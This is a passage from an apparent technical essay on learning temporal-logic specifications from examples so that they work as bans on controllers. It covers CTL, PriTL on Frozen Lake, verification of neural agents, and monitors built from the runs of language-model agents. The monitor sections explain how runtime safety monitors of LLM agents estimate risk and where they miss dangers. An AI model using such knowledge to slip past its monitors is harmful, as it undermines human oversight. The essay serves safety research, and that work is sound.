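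Two of the patterns, as written, have 17 and 19 subformulas, so a learner with a bound of ten could hardly have found them. For patterns within that bound, a completed counterexample-guided run cannot return a strictly weaker formula, because the pattern itself would be a better answer. Any failures on those patterns must come from the time limit or from formulas incomparable with the pattern. These failures are dangerous for someone who wants a ban, because the learned formula may allow behaviour that should be forbidden, and they occurred even with 10,000 good examples per pattern.

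The drone data had no known correct formula. One learned formula means that the drone either glides for the whole flight or never glides, and another means that every change of yaw comes with a change of roll. Both are readable descriptions of the recorded flights. Used as a specification, the first would forbid a drone from gliding for only part of a flight.

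## Which failures does a language-minimal formula let through?

Every language-minimal formula holds on the good model M, so checking it against M gives us no new information. A ban has to work on robots that the learner never saw, so we test the formulas on three variations of M. In M, the robot starts at s0, where it can wait or step to the dock at s1, and from the dock it returns to s0.

- **R1** has one more step from s0, to a state with the fact c (a collision), and from there the robot returns to s0.
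- **R2** has one more step from s0, to a state with no facts that the robot can never leave. It is the robot with the flat battery, earlier called M′.
- **R3** is harmless. It has to pass through a corridor, a state with no facts, on its way from s0 to the dock.

| Formula | R1 (collides) | R2 (gets stranded) | R3 (harmless) |
|---|---|---|---|
| EX d | accepts | accepts | rejects |
| AG ¬c | rejects | accepts | accepts |
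| AG EF d | accepts | rejects | accepts |

EX d misclassifies all three robots. It requires only that the dock be one step from the start, so it accepts robots that can collide or get stranded, and it rejects R3, whose dock is two steps away. AG EF d accepts R1 because the robot returns to s0 after every collision and can dock from there.

As shown earlier, EX d is language-minimal for B = 2, and the other two formulas are language-minimal for B = 3. At B = 3, the stronger formula EG EX d replaces EX d and gives the same three wrong verdicts.

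### Raising the size bound

AG(¬c ∧ EF d) has size six and judges all three robots correctly. It is language-minimal for B = 6 but stops being so when the bound is raised to B = 7, because AG(¬c ∧ EX EX d) also holds on M and is strictly stronger.

The new formula requires that, from every state the robot can reach, it can be at the dock exactly two steps later. M meets this condition because from s0 the robot can wait once and then dock, and from the dock it can return to s0 and dock again. R3 fails the condition in its corridor, one step from the dock, because it docks on the first step and has to leave on the second. The formula therefore rejects R3 even though it is harmless.

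The formulas below all hold on M, and each is strictly stronger than the one above it.

| Size | Formula | Failures it accepts | Verdict on R3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | EF d | R1 and R2 | accepts |
| 3 | AG EF d | R1 | accepts |
| 6 | AG(¬c ∧ EF d) | neither | accepts |
| 7 | AG(¬c ∧ EX EX d) | neither | rejects |
| 14 | characteristic formula of M | neither | rejects |

If a formula in this chain rejects a robot, every stronger formula rejects it too. Each row of the table therefore has no more misses and no fewer false alarms than the row above it. The best row is the one that matches the true rule, but an engineer who knew which row that was would not need to learn the formula.

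A learner that returns a single formula need not follow such a chain as B grows. At B = 3 it may return AG ¬c, which rejects R1. At B = 4 it may return AG EX EX d, which is language-minimal for that bound and accepts R1. A larger bound can thus reintroduce a miss that a smaller one avoided. The false alarm can occur at any bound of two or more. EX d holds on M, so at each of these bounds some language-minimal formula must imply EX d, and every formula that implies EX d rejects R3.

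Adding R3 to the good models eliminates both EX d and AG(¬c ∧ EX EX d), but the same problem returns by B = 9. AG(¬c ∧ EX EX EX EX d) holds on M and on R3, and it rejects a harmless robot whose dock is five steps away. With k copies of EX, such a formula has size k + 5. For any finite set of collision-free robots that each have a dock, can wait somewhere, and can get from any of their states to any other, there is a k for which all of them satisfy the formula. A fixed set of good models can therefore rule out such formulas only up to a limited size bound B.

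*Inferring DFA without Negative Examples* describes its bound on the number of states as determining "the degree of approximation", which is fair when the goal is to summarise data. For a ban, the bound also sets the balance between passing dangerous controllers and rejecting harmless ones, and the good models give no information about where that balance should lie.

### One answer out of several

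At B = 3, AG ¬c lets R2 through and AG EF d lets R1 through. If the true rule requires both formulas, every good model satisfies both, so more good models cannot help the learner choose between them. Raising B to 6 allows a single formula that expresses both properties, with the drawbacks just described.

Returning all the language-minimal formulas and joining them with "and" gives a conjunction that rejects R1 and R2 even at B = 3, in line with the one-sided guarantee described earlier. The conjunction also rejects R3, because it implies EX d. An engineer can avoid rejecting R3 by deleting the formulas responsible or by supplying R3 as a good model.

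Research on temporal queries, which are formulas with a gap to fill, shows when several answers can arise. According to *Temporal-Logic Query Checking over Finite Data Streams* (2020), Chan identified a fragment of CTL in which each gap has a unique strongest filling. The query AG ? has this property because if AG f and AG g both hold, so does AG(f ∧ g). The query EF ? lacks it, since on M the gap can be filled with "docked and not colliding" or with "neither docked nor colliding", and no single filling is stronger than both.

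Finding every strongest filling can take a lot of computation. *Flow Logic* (2018), which studies such queries for networks that carry flow, notes that the search has to examine all possible fillings, as it does for CTL*. With n facts there are 2 to the power 2ⁿ possible fillings, which is 16 for two facts and more than four billion for five.

*Synthesizing Specifications* (Park, D'Antoni and Reps, 2023) presents spyro, a tool that searches for properties of programs without listing every candidate. It takes the definitions of some program functions and a small language for stating properties. It then looks for properties that hold of the functions and for which the language contains no stronger property that also holds. This becomes the definition of language-minimality if we replace the program with M's characteristic formula and the language with the CTL formulas of size at most B.

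For a function that reverses a list, spyro finds, among other things, that the output is as long as the input and that reversing twice restores the original. Neither property implies the other, so the tool returns both. It strengthens one property until nothing in the language is stronger, then looks for another that is incomparable with those it has. Park and colleagues point out that single properties are small enough for existing synthesis tools to handle, but the whole conjunction may be too large.

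A CTL learner could proceed in the same way. After finding one language-minimal formula, it would look for another formula within the size bound that holds on M but does not follow from the first, and strengthen it until it was also language-minimal. It would repeat this until the conjunction of the formulas it had found implied every formula within the size bound that holds on M. The procedure must end if there is a size bound, but it might not otherwise. Park and colleagues give an example in which the best conjunction is infinite.

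*LOUD* (2024) observes that a user can stop a similar algorithm at any point and keep a valid conjunction, though not the best one. For a ban, this is a reason not to stop early. On M at B = 3, a search that stopped after finding AG EF d and EG EX d would have two true statements about the robot, but neither would reject R1.

Another option is to ask a person about the cases on which the candidate formulas disagree. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (Roy and Huang, 2026) does this for linear-time formulas. For AG ¬c and AG EF d, the cases of disagreement could be R1 and R2.

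### A bound too small for the rule

Suppose again that the true rule is AG(¬c ∧ EF d), but B = 5. No formula of size five or less that holds on M implies this rule, so any formula the learner returns will accept some forbidden robot. One candidate of size five is AG E[¬c U d], which requires that the robot can always reach the dock without colliding on the way. It classifies R1, R2 and R3 correctly, because R1 violates it in the collision state.

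A robot might behave like M but sometimes strike the dock as it arrives. Both c and d hold in the state where this happens. The formula AG E[¬c U d] accepts this robot because the robot is already docked in that state, and "until" then places no condition on c. An engineer who tested the formula only on R1, R2 and R3 would find nothing wrong with it.

Raising B to six allows the learner to return the true rule, but it may still return a different formula. Returning all minimal formulas helps more here, because each requirement only has to fit within the bound separately, and B = 3 is enough for both.

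More good models do not help, because each one can only shrink the set of formulas that fit. Additional data did restore a missing requirement in *Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems* (2025), but that method learns from bad examples as well as good ones. Its examples are Markov chains, models whose steps have probabilities. For the task "reach *a*, and after that *b*", a sample of ten gave a formula requiring only that the system reach *b* with probability above 0.97. Larger samples added the requirement that it reach *a* with probability above 0.94. For another task, to reach *b* once and *a* again and again, the formula lacked the requirement about *a* until the sample grew to 50.

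The longer formulas are more precise, as the paper says, but the one for the first task still does not require a to come before b. A system that usually did b first would satisfy it. If the order mattered for safety, the larger sample would have fixed only the more visible part of the problem.

### A vocabulary without the relevant fact

The drifting robot K hits a wall if it keeps waiting. If the log omits c, K is bisimilar to M, so even M's characteristic formula accepts K. A larger bound, a longer list of formulas or more good models cannot fix this, because none of them adds c to the log.

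Unlike K, R1 loses time when it collides, because the robot must return to s0 before it can dock. AG(d ∨ EX d) requires the robot always to be at the dock or one step from it, so it rejects R1 without mentioning c. It also rejects R3, which starts two steps from the dock. A learned formula can thus catch an unrecorded failure through its side effects, but it then also bans harmless behaviour with the same side effects.

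A trained controller's log may well omit information about a harm that nobody considered when choosing what to record. For example, a warehouse robot that parks in front of a fire exit may never collide and may always be able to dock. If the log records only collisions (c) and docking (d), a formula learned from it cannot mention the exit.

### A failure inside the good model

Suppose the engineer uses R1 as the good model because nobody noticed its collision state. The formula must hold on the good model, so every formula the learner can return accepts R1, and the learner can no longer return AG ¬c or anything that implies it.

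Language-minimality makes this worse, because the search for the most restrictive formula doesn't distinguish faults from intended behaviour and so can turn a fault into a requirement. At B = 2, one of the language-minimal formulas for R1 is EX c, which requires that the robot be able to collide at its first step and therefore rejects M, the robot that never collides. At B = 3, AG EF c also holds on R1, and it requires that a collision always remain possible. For a large enough B, the only answer is R1's characteristic formula, which also requires that the collision be possible.

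Adding M to the good models rules out EX c and AG EF c, because M satisfies neither. AG ¬c stays excluded because it still fails on R1. Returning all minimal formulas does not help either, since the one-sided guarantee assumes that the good models obey the true rule.

An engineer can easily protect against failures that already have a name by checking AG ¬c on the good model before learning anything. The danger is in failures that nobody thought to check for, which nobody will find by reading through a model with thousands of states generated from a trained policy.

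Errors in the records are a related problem. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, note that existing methods typically assume demonstrations are correct or, at worst, wrongly labelled, but real records have sensor faults and lost data. Their method generates possible versions of each recorded run that differ from it in a few entries, and the learned formula must agree with at least one version of each run.

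If a log contained a single spurious collision, this tolerance could preserve the ban on collisions, because one version of the log would have no collision. It could also preserve the ban after a single real collision, although the method would then be treating a true report as a sensor fault. It would still fail if collisions were frequent. The method is for linear-time formulas, and a CTL version would need a way to generate plausible variants of a whole model.

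### States merged too freely

Even when c and d are the right facts, a model can merge a safe state with an unsafe one. A program that builds models from logs and treats all moments with the same facts as one state turns R2 into M, as described earlier. It also turns R3 into M by merging the corridor with s0. Every formula learned from M then accepts both robots, whatever the bound, so checking does not reveal the failure.

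Merging states can add runs to a model but never removes any, so if the merged model satisfies AG ¬c, the original does too. Requirements that something always remain possible, such as AG EF d, are unreliable on a merged model because it may contain a path to d that the original lacks.

The engineer needs a finer model. Once the program keeps the stranded state separate from s0, AG EF d rejects R2. Using a larger B, all the minimal formulas, or more good models built in the original way would not help.

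### Description and prohibition

One could object that these tests are unfair. Roy and Neider set out to find a formula that "concisely represents the possible behavior of the given model", and by that standard most of the outputs above are right. EG EX d is true of M and describes a specific property of it, that the robot can stay one step from its dock indefinitely. The formula is false of R3 because R3 behaves differently, and it would be a less informative description of M if it were true of R3 as well.

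Roy and colleagues take a similar view of their linear-time formulas and automata, which they present as explanations of black-box systems. They acknowledge that such an algorithm cannot overcome Gold's result on learning from good examples alone, but they value the concise description it produces. Bordais and Neider also intend such a model to explain a system's past behaviour.

This reply seems correct but limited. Every language-minimal formula is by definition true of the system it was learned from, which is all a description requires. To work as a prohibition, the formula would have to separate other harmful systems from harmless ones, and nothing in the definition refers to harm. EX d can therefore be a good description of M and a useless ban, even if the algorithm makes no error.

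The papers can also be read the other way, however. Roy and Neider open with the shortage of specifications for formal verification and call their output a specification, and Roy and colleagues list verification and the classification of unseen behaviour among the uses of learned formulas. Checking a new controller against a learned formula means using the formula to judge a system other than the one it describes.

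A strict description is useful for detecting changes between versions of a controller. If an engineer learns EG EX d from one version and the next version violates it, the behaviour has changed, and someone should look at how. This check would correctly flag R3, whose route to the dock is new. It would not flag R1 or R2, because both can still wait beside the dock as M does.

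## What has been learned from the behaviour of trained policies?

The docking robot's model is simple enough to draw, but a trained policy is a program or a neural network, so learning a formula from it starts with building a model. Someone who knows both the policy and the environment's probabilities can compute the model exactly. If the states consist of real numbers, the builder has to group them or follow the policy for a limited number of steps. Someone who has only recorded runs must estimate the model from them.

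### A policy in a known environment

Researchers usually describe an environment with random effects as a Markov decision process, which gives the probability of each next state for every state and action. A fixed policy determines the action, so only the random transitions remain, and these form a Markov chain.

This step loses nothing if the chain's states include the policy's memory. *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* (Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) defines the chain for a policy that may use its whole history. Each state pairs an environment state with a history, so the chain has infinitely many states. A policy with finite memory gives a finite chain, with at most one state for each pair of an environment state and a memory value.

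In one of their examples, a robot on a small grid sees only the colour of its cell, and each move fails with probability 0.1. The policy tries to move right three times and then moves up and down between two safe cells. The probability that all three moves right succeed is 0.9³ = 0.729, and if they do, the robot is safe for ever. A model that left out the count of moves would include runs in which the robot tries to move right a fourth time, which this policy never does.

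Deleting the probabilities and keeping every step that has a positive one turns the chain into a Kripke structure. On a finite chain, the formulas for the docking robot then have these meanings:

- AG ¬c holds exactly when the probability of never colliding is 1. If a collision is reachable at all, some finite path leads to it, and that path has a positive probability.
- AG EF d holds exactly when the robot docks again and again with probability 1. If the dock is always reachable, there is a lowest chance of reaching it within a fixed number of steps, and the robot gets that chance repeatedly.
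- AF d can fail even though the robot docks with probability 1. If the robot at s0 waits or docks with equal probability, it is certain to dock eventually, but the run that waits for ever still makes AF d false.

CTL ignores how rare a collision is and counts a run with a collision as a violation even if that run has probability zero. A probabilistic logic avoids both problems but requires choosing a probability threshold.

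### How PriTL learns

*Learning Probabilistic Temporal Logic Specifications for Stochastic Systems*, by Roy, Pote, Parker and Kwiatkowska, presents PriTL, a tool that learns probabilistic temporal logic formulas from good and bad Markov chains. A basic formula has the form P>m[φ], which means the linear-time formula φ holds with probability above m. PriTL can join basic formulas with "and" and "or". The results are not CTL formulas, because P replaces the quantifiers A and E and cannot appear inside a temporal operator.

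The search has three parts:

1. PriTL lists linear-time formulas in order of size, counting each operator and each literal, such as h or ¬h, as one. It skips redundant ones such as F F a, which means the same as F a.
2. For each formula φ, the model checker PRISM computes the probability that φ holds on each chain. Let p be the lowest value among the good chains and n the highest among the bad ones. If p exceeds n by more than a tolerance, 0.05 in the experiments, PriTL returns P>m[φ] with m = (p + n)/2.
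3. If no single formula works, PriTL gives each remaining one the threshold that classifies the most chains correctly. It scores each by that number of chains divided by 1 + √size, and combines the ten best with the others.

PriTL also discards formulas that cannot help, such as those with probability zero in every state of every good chain. In the largest search on trained policies, these shortcuts left 476 of 7,314 formulas to check.

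The paper sets the threshold m midway between p and n to reduce overfitting, but this makes a ban lenient. Since p is at most 1 and n must be more than 0.05 lower, m is always below 0.975. A single formula from part 2 therefore accepts some policies that break the rule in one run out of forty. Combined formulas can have higher thresholds.

The same limit seems to appear in an experiment on two versions of a protocol for exchanging secrets. PriTL separated them by how likely one party was to learn a secret first, and the threshold rose from 0.88 to 0.97 as the number of secrets grew. With still more secrets, PriTL found no formula within its limits. The two versions presumably still differed, but by less than the tolerance.

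### Policies on a frozen lake

The main experiments use Frozen Lake, a standard test environment for reinforcement learning. The agent crosses an 8 by 8 grid of ice with two campsites (a and b) and several holes (h). It moves in the intended direction with probability 1/3 and slips to each side with probability 1/3.

For each comparison, the researchers trained policies on a correct task and on one or two less demanding tasks, then took ten good and ten bad policies. They checked each policy every ten training episodes and kept the first ten versions that completed the task they were trained on with probability above 0.99. The ten examples for a task may therefore be nearly identical versions of one policy.

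| Task of the good policies | Task of the bad policies | Learned formula | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| F a ∧ G ¬h | F a | P>0.76[G ¬h] | 1.8 |
| F a ∧ G ¬h | F a, or G ¬h | P>0.76[¬h U a] | 3.4 |
| F G a ∧ G ¬h | F a ∧ G ¬h | P>0.49[F G a], or P>0.49[G F a] | 4.9 |
| G F a ∧ G F ¬a ∧ G ¬h | F G a ∧ G ¬h | P>0.5[G F ¬a] | 3.9 |
| F a ∧ F b ∧ G ¬h | F a ∧ G ¬h, or F b ∧ G ¬h | P>0.5[F a] ∧ P>0.99[F b] | 24.1 |

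Here F G a means that the agent eventually stays at a forever, and G F a means that it visits a infinitely often. The paper evaluates these formulas as explanations of how the two groups differ. They are short and accurate for that purpose, but they do much worse as specifications.

In the first comparison, both groups of policies had learned to reach the goal a, but only the good ones had also learned never to enter a hole. The formula requires only that the agent avoid holes with probability above 0.76. It omits the goal because the bad policies reached a just as reliably, so F a could not separate the two groups. A policy that stayed in a safe corner forever would therefore satisfy the formula.

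The threshold of 0.76 is also far below the good policies' probabilities of avoiding holes, which were all above 0.99. The learned formula therefore accepts a policy that falls into a hole on almost 24% of runs. For the midpoint to be 0.76, the best bad policy must have avoided holes with a probability of about 0.53.

The second comparison adds bad policies trained only to avoid holes. The learned formula, ¬h U a, now includes the goal. It requires the agent to reach a without entering a hole on the way, but permits a fall afterwards. The full task, F a ∧ G ¬h, would also separate the groups, but it has size five, while ¬h U a has size three.

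In the last three comparisons, the ban on holes no longer appears in the learned formulas, because every policy, good or bad, had learned to avoid holes. A smallest separating formula can never include such a shared requirement as a separate condition joined by "and". If the formula were ψ ∧ φ, with φ true of every bad model, then every bad model would have to fail ψ, so ψ alone would be a smaller separating formula. Learning a ban from good and bad models therefore requires at least one bad model that breaks it. The same argument applies to CTL.

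### What larger samples restored

In a second set of experiments, good and bad policies were trained on the same task. The good ones achieved it with probability at least 0.95, and the bad ones with probability between 0.5 and 0.9. Samples ranged from 10 to 60 policies. For ¬h U a, PriTL returned P>0.9[G ¬h] at every sample size, again omitting the goal of reaching a. For "visit a or b again and again", it always recovered the task, with a threshold of 0.93.

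For the task "reach a, and after that b", a sample of ten gave only P>0.97[F b]. Larger samples added P>0.94[F a] but still did not capture the order. The threshold of 0.97 implies that in the small sample the best bad policy reached b on about 94% of runs, while the good ones almost always did. That gap was just wide enough for a formula of size two to separate them. The larger samples presumably included a weaker good policy or a stronger bad one, which made the gap too narrow.

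The learned specification omits the order of a and b for a different reason. The labels came from the probability of F(a ∧ F b), so this formula separates every sample by construction. It has size five, the same as the learned F a and F b joined by "and". But PriTL combines short formulas before it reaches single formulas of size five. Once a combination fits, the algorithm as printed searches only for strictly smaller formulas, so it never reaches F(a ∧ F b).

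More policies of the same kind would not necessarily help. The sample would need a bad policy that reliably visits both camps in the wrong order, because only such a policy would stop the combination from separating the groups.

### Thresholds and "never"

A threshold applies to a single run. A policy that avoids holes with probability 0.76 has a 6% chance of avoiding them on ten runs in a row, so a probability that looks tolerable for one run may be far too low for a policy in daily use.

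One remedy would be to set the threshold at p, the value for the worst good policy, and to accept policies that equal it. This is the strictest threshold that the good examples allow, in the spirit of language-minimality. In the first comparison, the threshold would be above 0.99 instead of 0.76. It may reject some acceptable policies, but for a ban that is less serious than accepting a forbidden one.

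Requiring AG ¬h instead could be too strict. If a rare series of slips can carry a good policy into a hole, AG ¬h is false on that policy's model, so a learner that must accept the policy cannot return the formula. A ban for a random environment therefore needs a tolerated failure rate. The examples show the failure rates of good policies, but someone still has to decide what rate is acceptable.

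### Checking neural controllers against CTL

The policies above act on a finite grid, so a program can list every reachable state. Many neural controllers instead read real numbers, such as speeds and distances. *Formal Verification of Neural Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, 2020) shows how to check such controllers against part of CTL. The controller is a feed-forward network built from ReLU units, which output max(0, z) for an input z. Each action can have several outcomes, so the future branches.

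No algorithm can decide formulas of the form AF p for all such systems. Two real numbers can store the tape of a Turing machine in their decimal digits, and the environment's rules can update the tape. If p means "the machine has halted", an algorithm that decides AF p would solve the halting problem.

They therefore limited every temporal operator to a fixed number of steps, k. This turns the task into a mixed-integer linear program, a set of linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers. For each ReLU unit, one variable that is 0 or 1 records which of the unit's two cases applies. The solver searches for values that describe a violation within k steps.

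The journal version, *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments* (2021), applies this to a 3 by 3 Frozen Lake and a network with two hidden layers of 32 units. The agent avoided the holes on every run for up to ten steps. The check could not confirm that the agent would be at the goal after a given number of steps, which is unsurprising because slippery ice makes its movement unpredictable.

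Proving safety for ten steps took 111 seconds, and each extra step roughly tripled the time. Another procedure, which puts everything into one large program, reached its one-hour limit at nine steps.

The limit on steps does not matter on this lake. With nine cells, every reachable cell is at most eight steps from the start, so a proof for eight steps also proves that the agent never enters a hole. But running the network once on each cell and then using ordinary model checking would give the same answer. The method is worth using when the states are continuous, but in that case a check of k steps misses a failure at step k + 1.

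Akintunde and colleagues also tested a system of nine networks that advises pilots how to avoid another aircraft. The other aircraft starts 129 to 133 feet below, and the solver covers every altitude in that range at once. The property requires the two aircraft to stay more than 100 feet apart vertically. The descending pilot follows the advice but can choose among three accelerations each second. At an initial descent of 19.5 feet per second, the aircraft kept the required separation for all ten seconds. At 22.5 feet per second, the solver found a case in which they were only 97.7 feet apart after three seconds.

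The group also applied the approach to strategies in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2020), which uses a step-limited version of ATL. The agents in that paper perceive the world through neural networks but choose their actions with conventional code.

More recent work has moved to linear time. *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents* (Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti, 2025) verifies several agents together, including agents with memory, whose internal state becomes part of the model. To cover runs of unlimited length, the method searches for invariants, which are conditions that hold at the start and that every step preserves. An invariant that excludes collisions proves that none ever happens. The problem remains undecidable in general, so a search can end without an answer. The method can verify "never collide", but linear-time logic has no equivalent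 of AG EF d.

The alternative to limiting steps is to group states. In *Branching Bisimulation Learning*, Abate, Giacobbe and colleagues (2025) train a decision tree to sort the states of a very large or infinite system into finitely many groups. A solver then checks the grouping against every possible step and returns a counterexample if the grouping fails. If the grouping passes, every CTL formula that does not use X, the "next" operator, has the same truth value in the grouped system as in the original.

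Losing X could help a learner. EX d and AG(¬c ∧ EX EX d) reject a harmless robot only because its dock is further away, and a learner working on grouped states would have to leave such formulas out. Some accidental requirements would still remain. AG(¬d → EG ¬d), which says that an undocked robot can always stay undocked, holds on the docking robot's model M but fails for the harmless robot R3, which has to dock once it is in its corridor.

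All of these methods check formulas that someone has already written, and none learns a formula. They could still supply models to a CTL learner or test the formulas it returns.

### Models estimated from the runs of language-model agents

A language-model agent has no manageable list of states. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes Kripke structures in which each state records the agent's task, memory and past tool calls, and is labelled with facts such as "authenticated" and "budget exceeded". Some systems build the structure from the agent's plans. Others define it in advance and assume that the language model may choose any available action. If AG ¬c holds on a structure defined this way, it holds whatever the language model does, provided that the structure includes every action the agent can take.

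Some tools check an agent's actions directly against rules. *LogicGuard* (2025) does this for each step of a language-model agent, using linear-time rules, in household tasks and Minecraft. Estimating a Markov chain also makes it possible to predict what the agent may do next.

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) estimates such a chain and uses it to warn of danger. An expert chooses a few yes-or-no conditions, and each combination of answers becomes a state. The program counts how often one state follows another in recorded runs. The expert also defines the unsafe states, so the program does not learn the rule, which is AG ¬unsafe. During a run, the monitor computes the probability of staying safe from the current state and intervenes if that probability falls below a threshold.

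They tested this on simulated household tasks with an agent based on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, using 30 runs per task to estimate each chain. With the threshold at 0.9, the results were:

| Response to a warning | Unsafe | Task completed |
|---|---|---|
| no monitor | 40.63% | 59.38% |
| stop the agent | 2.60% | 10.42% |
| warn the agent and let it reconsider | 14.07% | 47.74% |

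Stopping the agent made it safe mainly by preventing it from completing its tasks. With a warning instead, it still completed about four fifths as many tasks as it did without intervention. These rates are a poor guide to current agents, which are far more capable. The monitor's threshold was also hard to set in a separate test on a driving simulator. The monitor raised no false alarms on safe drives at a threshold of 0.3, but it raised them on 75% of safe drives at 0.5 and on all of them at 0.7.

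A monitor can miss the danger it is meant to predict if its conditions leave out relevant information. One rule forbids the agent to stay out of the kitchen for longer than a set time while the stove is on. The conditions are whether the stove is on, whether the agent is in the kitchen, and whether the time is up. If the limit is ten minutes, an agent that has been away for one minute is in the same state as one that has been away for nine, so the chain gives both the same risk. Wang and colleagues solve this problem for traffic rules with deadlines by adding a countdown to the state.

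Thirty runs are also too few for a guarantee. Estimating the probability of staying safe to within 0.1, with 95% confidence, would take between 530 and about 100,000 runs for each household chain. Even then, a policy estimated to be perfectly safe could still fail 10% of the time. The guarantee also assumes that the chosen conditions capture everything that affects what happens next.

*Measuring the Unmeasurable* (2026) replaces the expert's conditions with clusters. Its program, TraceToChain, describes each of an agent's steps by features such as the tool used and any error code, then groups similar steps into states. It also adds two final states, success and failure. Statistical tests check whether the next state depends only on the current one, as a Markov chain assumes, and whether the chain predicts how long success takes.

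The paper fitted chains to half of the runs from each of seven controlled test systems and compared them with the other half. The predicted probability of success within a given number of steps was off by at most 0.053, which is small for measuring reliability but large compared with the failure rates that a ban has to control. The paper leaves real runs from SWE-bench (software-repair tasks) and τ-bench (tests of agents that use tools and talk to users) to future work.

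### Steps that nobody recorded

Both programs normally handle steps that never occurred in the recorded runs by smoothing, which adds one imaginary observation of each possible step. Suppose an agent has left some state 30 times, always safely, and could have gone to three states, one of them unsafe. Smoothing gives the unsafe step a probability of 1/33, or about 3%, instead of zero.

Smoothing makes little difference to an estimate based on thousands of runs, but it determines whether a CTL formula is true. With smoothing, AG ¬unsafe is false if any possible step leads from a reachable state to an unsafe one, even if no agent has ever taken that step. Without smoothing, the formula is true if no recorded run reached an unsafe state.

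Wang and colleagues use smoothing for the household agent but not for driving, where the guarantee would require too many runs. Their description of the states is ambiguous. The text includes every combination of conditions, but the pseudo-code includes only those that occurred in a run. Under the pseudo-code, an unsafe state that did not occur in any run is missing from the chain, and smoothing cannot add it.

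In TraceToChain, smoothing removes everything a CTL learner could use, because it gives every cluster a step to every other cluster, to success and to failure. If "success" and "failure" are the only facts, all the clusters are bisimilar, and so are the models of any two agents. No CTL formula could then separate an agent that almost always succeeds from one that almost always fails, because the difference between them lies entirely in the probabilities.

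No one seems to have learned a CTL formula from the runs of a language-model agent yet. Anyone who tries will need to label the states with meaningful facts and justify treating each unrecorded step as possible or impossible.

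## How can failures that nobody has observed be brought into the learning?

A good model contains no information about harm, and mutating it adds none, so someone has to supply that information. The methods below get it from a person's judgement, engineers' knowledge of the rule, a deliberate search for failures, or what a careful demonstrator avoided.

### Asking a person

The counterexample-guided algorithm already generates cases worth asking an engineer about. One was the robot that starts at the dock and returns to it at every second step. The algorithm treated this robot as a negative, which ruled out AG EF d, but an engineer would have called it harmless. Adding it to the good models instead removes ¬d, EX d, EG ¬d and EG EX d, because all four are false of it, and keeps AG ¬c and AG EF d.

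Roy and Huang use such questions to learn linear-time formulas on finite runs. Their program lists every formula up to a given size that agrees with the labels so far (the version space). It picks one formula as its hypothesis and a second to compare with it, then finds a run on which the two disagree. A teacher labels that run as acceptable or unacceptable, and the program removes every formula that disagrees with the label. This always removes one of the two and can remove thousands of others. If no run separates the two formulas, they are equivalent, and the program drops the second without needing a label.

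In one example, a robot must follow every pickup with a delivery before it picks up anything else. A weaker candidate specification requires only that some delivery come after each pickup. The run "pickup, pickup, deliver" satisfies only the weaker specification, so the user eliminates that candidate by answering "no" to the run.

If every label halved the list, 23 labels would reduce five million formulas to one. The proven guarantee is much weaker, since a label is certain to remove only one group of equivalent formulas. In the experiments, targets of size seven, with up to 5.1 million candidates, took an average of 20.9 labels, which is close to the ideal and includes ten for an initial random sample. When the program compared its hypothesis with every rival, it found a formula equivalent to the target in all 180 runs. But the teacher was a program that never made a mistake, and the size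 limit was always one above the target's size, so the target was always on the list.

The docking robot shows what can happen when the true rule is missing from the list. In this example, the true rule is AG(¬c ∧ EF d), which has size six, and B = 3. The engineer accepts M and rejects both the colliding robot R1 and the stranded robot R2. Rejecting R1 removes AG EF d, and rejecting R2 removes AG ¬c. No formula of size three or less accepts M and rejects both R1 and R2, so the list is now empty. This is useful because it shows that B is too small or that a label is wrong.

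It is worse if a wrong formula survives. The program only queries cases that the candidates classify differently, so it never tests a mistake that all of them share. For example, formulas over c and d can't represent a blocked fire exit, so a blocked exit will never make two of them give different results.

An experiment with misleading hints gives some idea of how often a wrong formula survives. The teacher can say what kind of requirement is missing, and the program can restrict its list of candidates to formulas of that kind. When Roy and Huang deliberately made these hints wrong, the program identified the target in 74 of 100 runs without an environment and in 43 of 80 runs in simulated environments. It widened the list only when no formula on it fitted the labels, and often one did. The same wrong hints did no harm when they only determined which candidates came first. An engineer's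 hunch about the form of a rule should therefore affect only the order of the search.

For CTL, the engineer would have to judge models instead of runs, because no single run can show whether AG EF d holds. R2 is easy enough to judge from a diagram, which shows that the robot can wait, dock, or enter a place it can never leave. But the satisfiability check that finds a model satisfying only one of two formulas may return one too large to read. Some models would also be absurd, such as one in which the robot is docked and colliding for ever. Roy and Huang avoid impossible runs by following the transitions of a given environment, and a CTL version could show only models that some controller could produce in the robot's actual surroundings.

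### Language models as learners

Listing every candidate formula soon takes a lot of computation. Raising Roy and Huang's size limit to nine produced 31.4 million formulas, and a single run took 70 seconds and 3.4 gigabytes. A language model can propose a formula without listing the others.

*Counterexample Guided Learning in the Large using Reasoning Agents* (Liu, Sala and colleagues, 2026) tested this on regular expressions, which are patterns that describe sets of strings. The language model proposes an expression, and a teacher program compares it with the target and returns strings on which the two differ. The teacher groups similar strings, so S[0-9]#run stands for ten of them. The model then explains what was wrong with its last attempt and checks each new expression against all the examples before submitting it.

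On the hardest group of simple expressions, gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, had a success rate of 3.2% with randomly chosen examples, 23.8% with counterexamples, and 38.1% once the explaining and checking were added. Its success rate on the hardest group from a richer language rose from 38.9% to 74.1%. GPT-5.4 at its highest reasoning setting reached 85.7% on the hardest simple expressions, and newer models may well do better. Grouping the strings raised success from 47.6% to 85.7% on simple expressions of medium difficulty.

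The teacher in these experiments knew the target specification, which nobody knows when the aim is to discover one. A CTL version could keep the checking step, since a model checker can test a proposed formula on every good and bad model at hand. But it would still need someone to label new cases, and it would lose the guarantee of language-minimality, because a language model's failure to find a stronger formula does not prove that none exists.

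A language model trained on text saying that robots should not block fire exits might suggest a fact that the engineer forgot to record. This possible gain cannot be tested with regular expressions.

### Constraints on the formula

An engineer often knows something about the rule before learning starts. *Constrained LTL Specification Learning from Examples* (Zhang, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot that moves between regions A, B and R, where R is dangerous. In the good run the robot visits A and then stays in B, and in the bad run it goes from B to R and stays there. A learner may return "start in A, then stay in B for ever", which separates the two runs but doesn't mention R.

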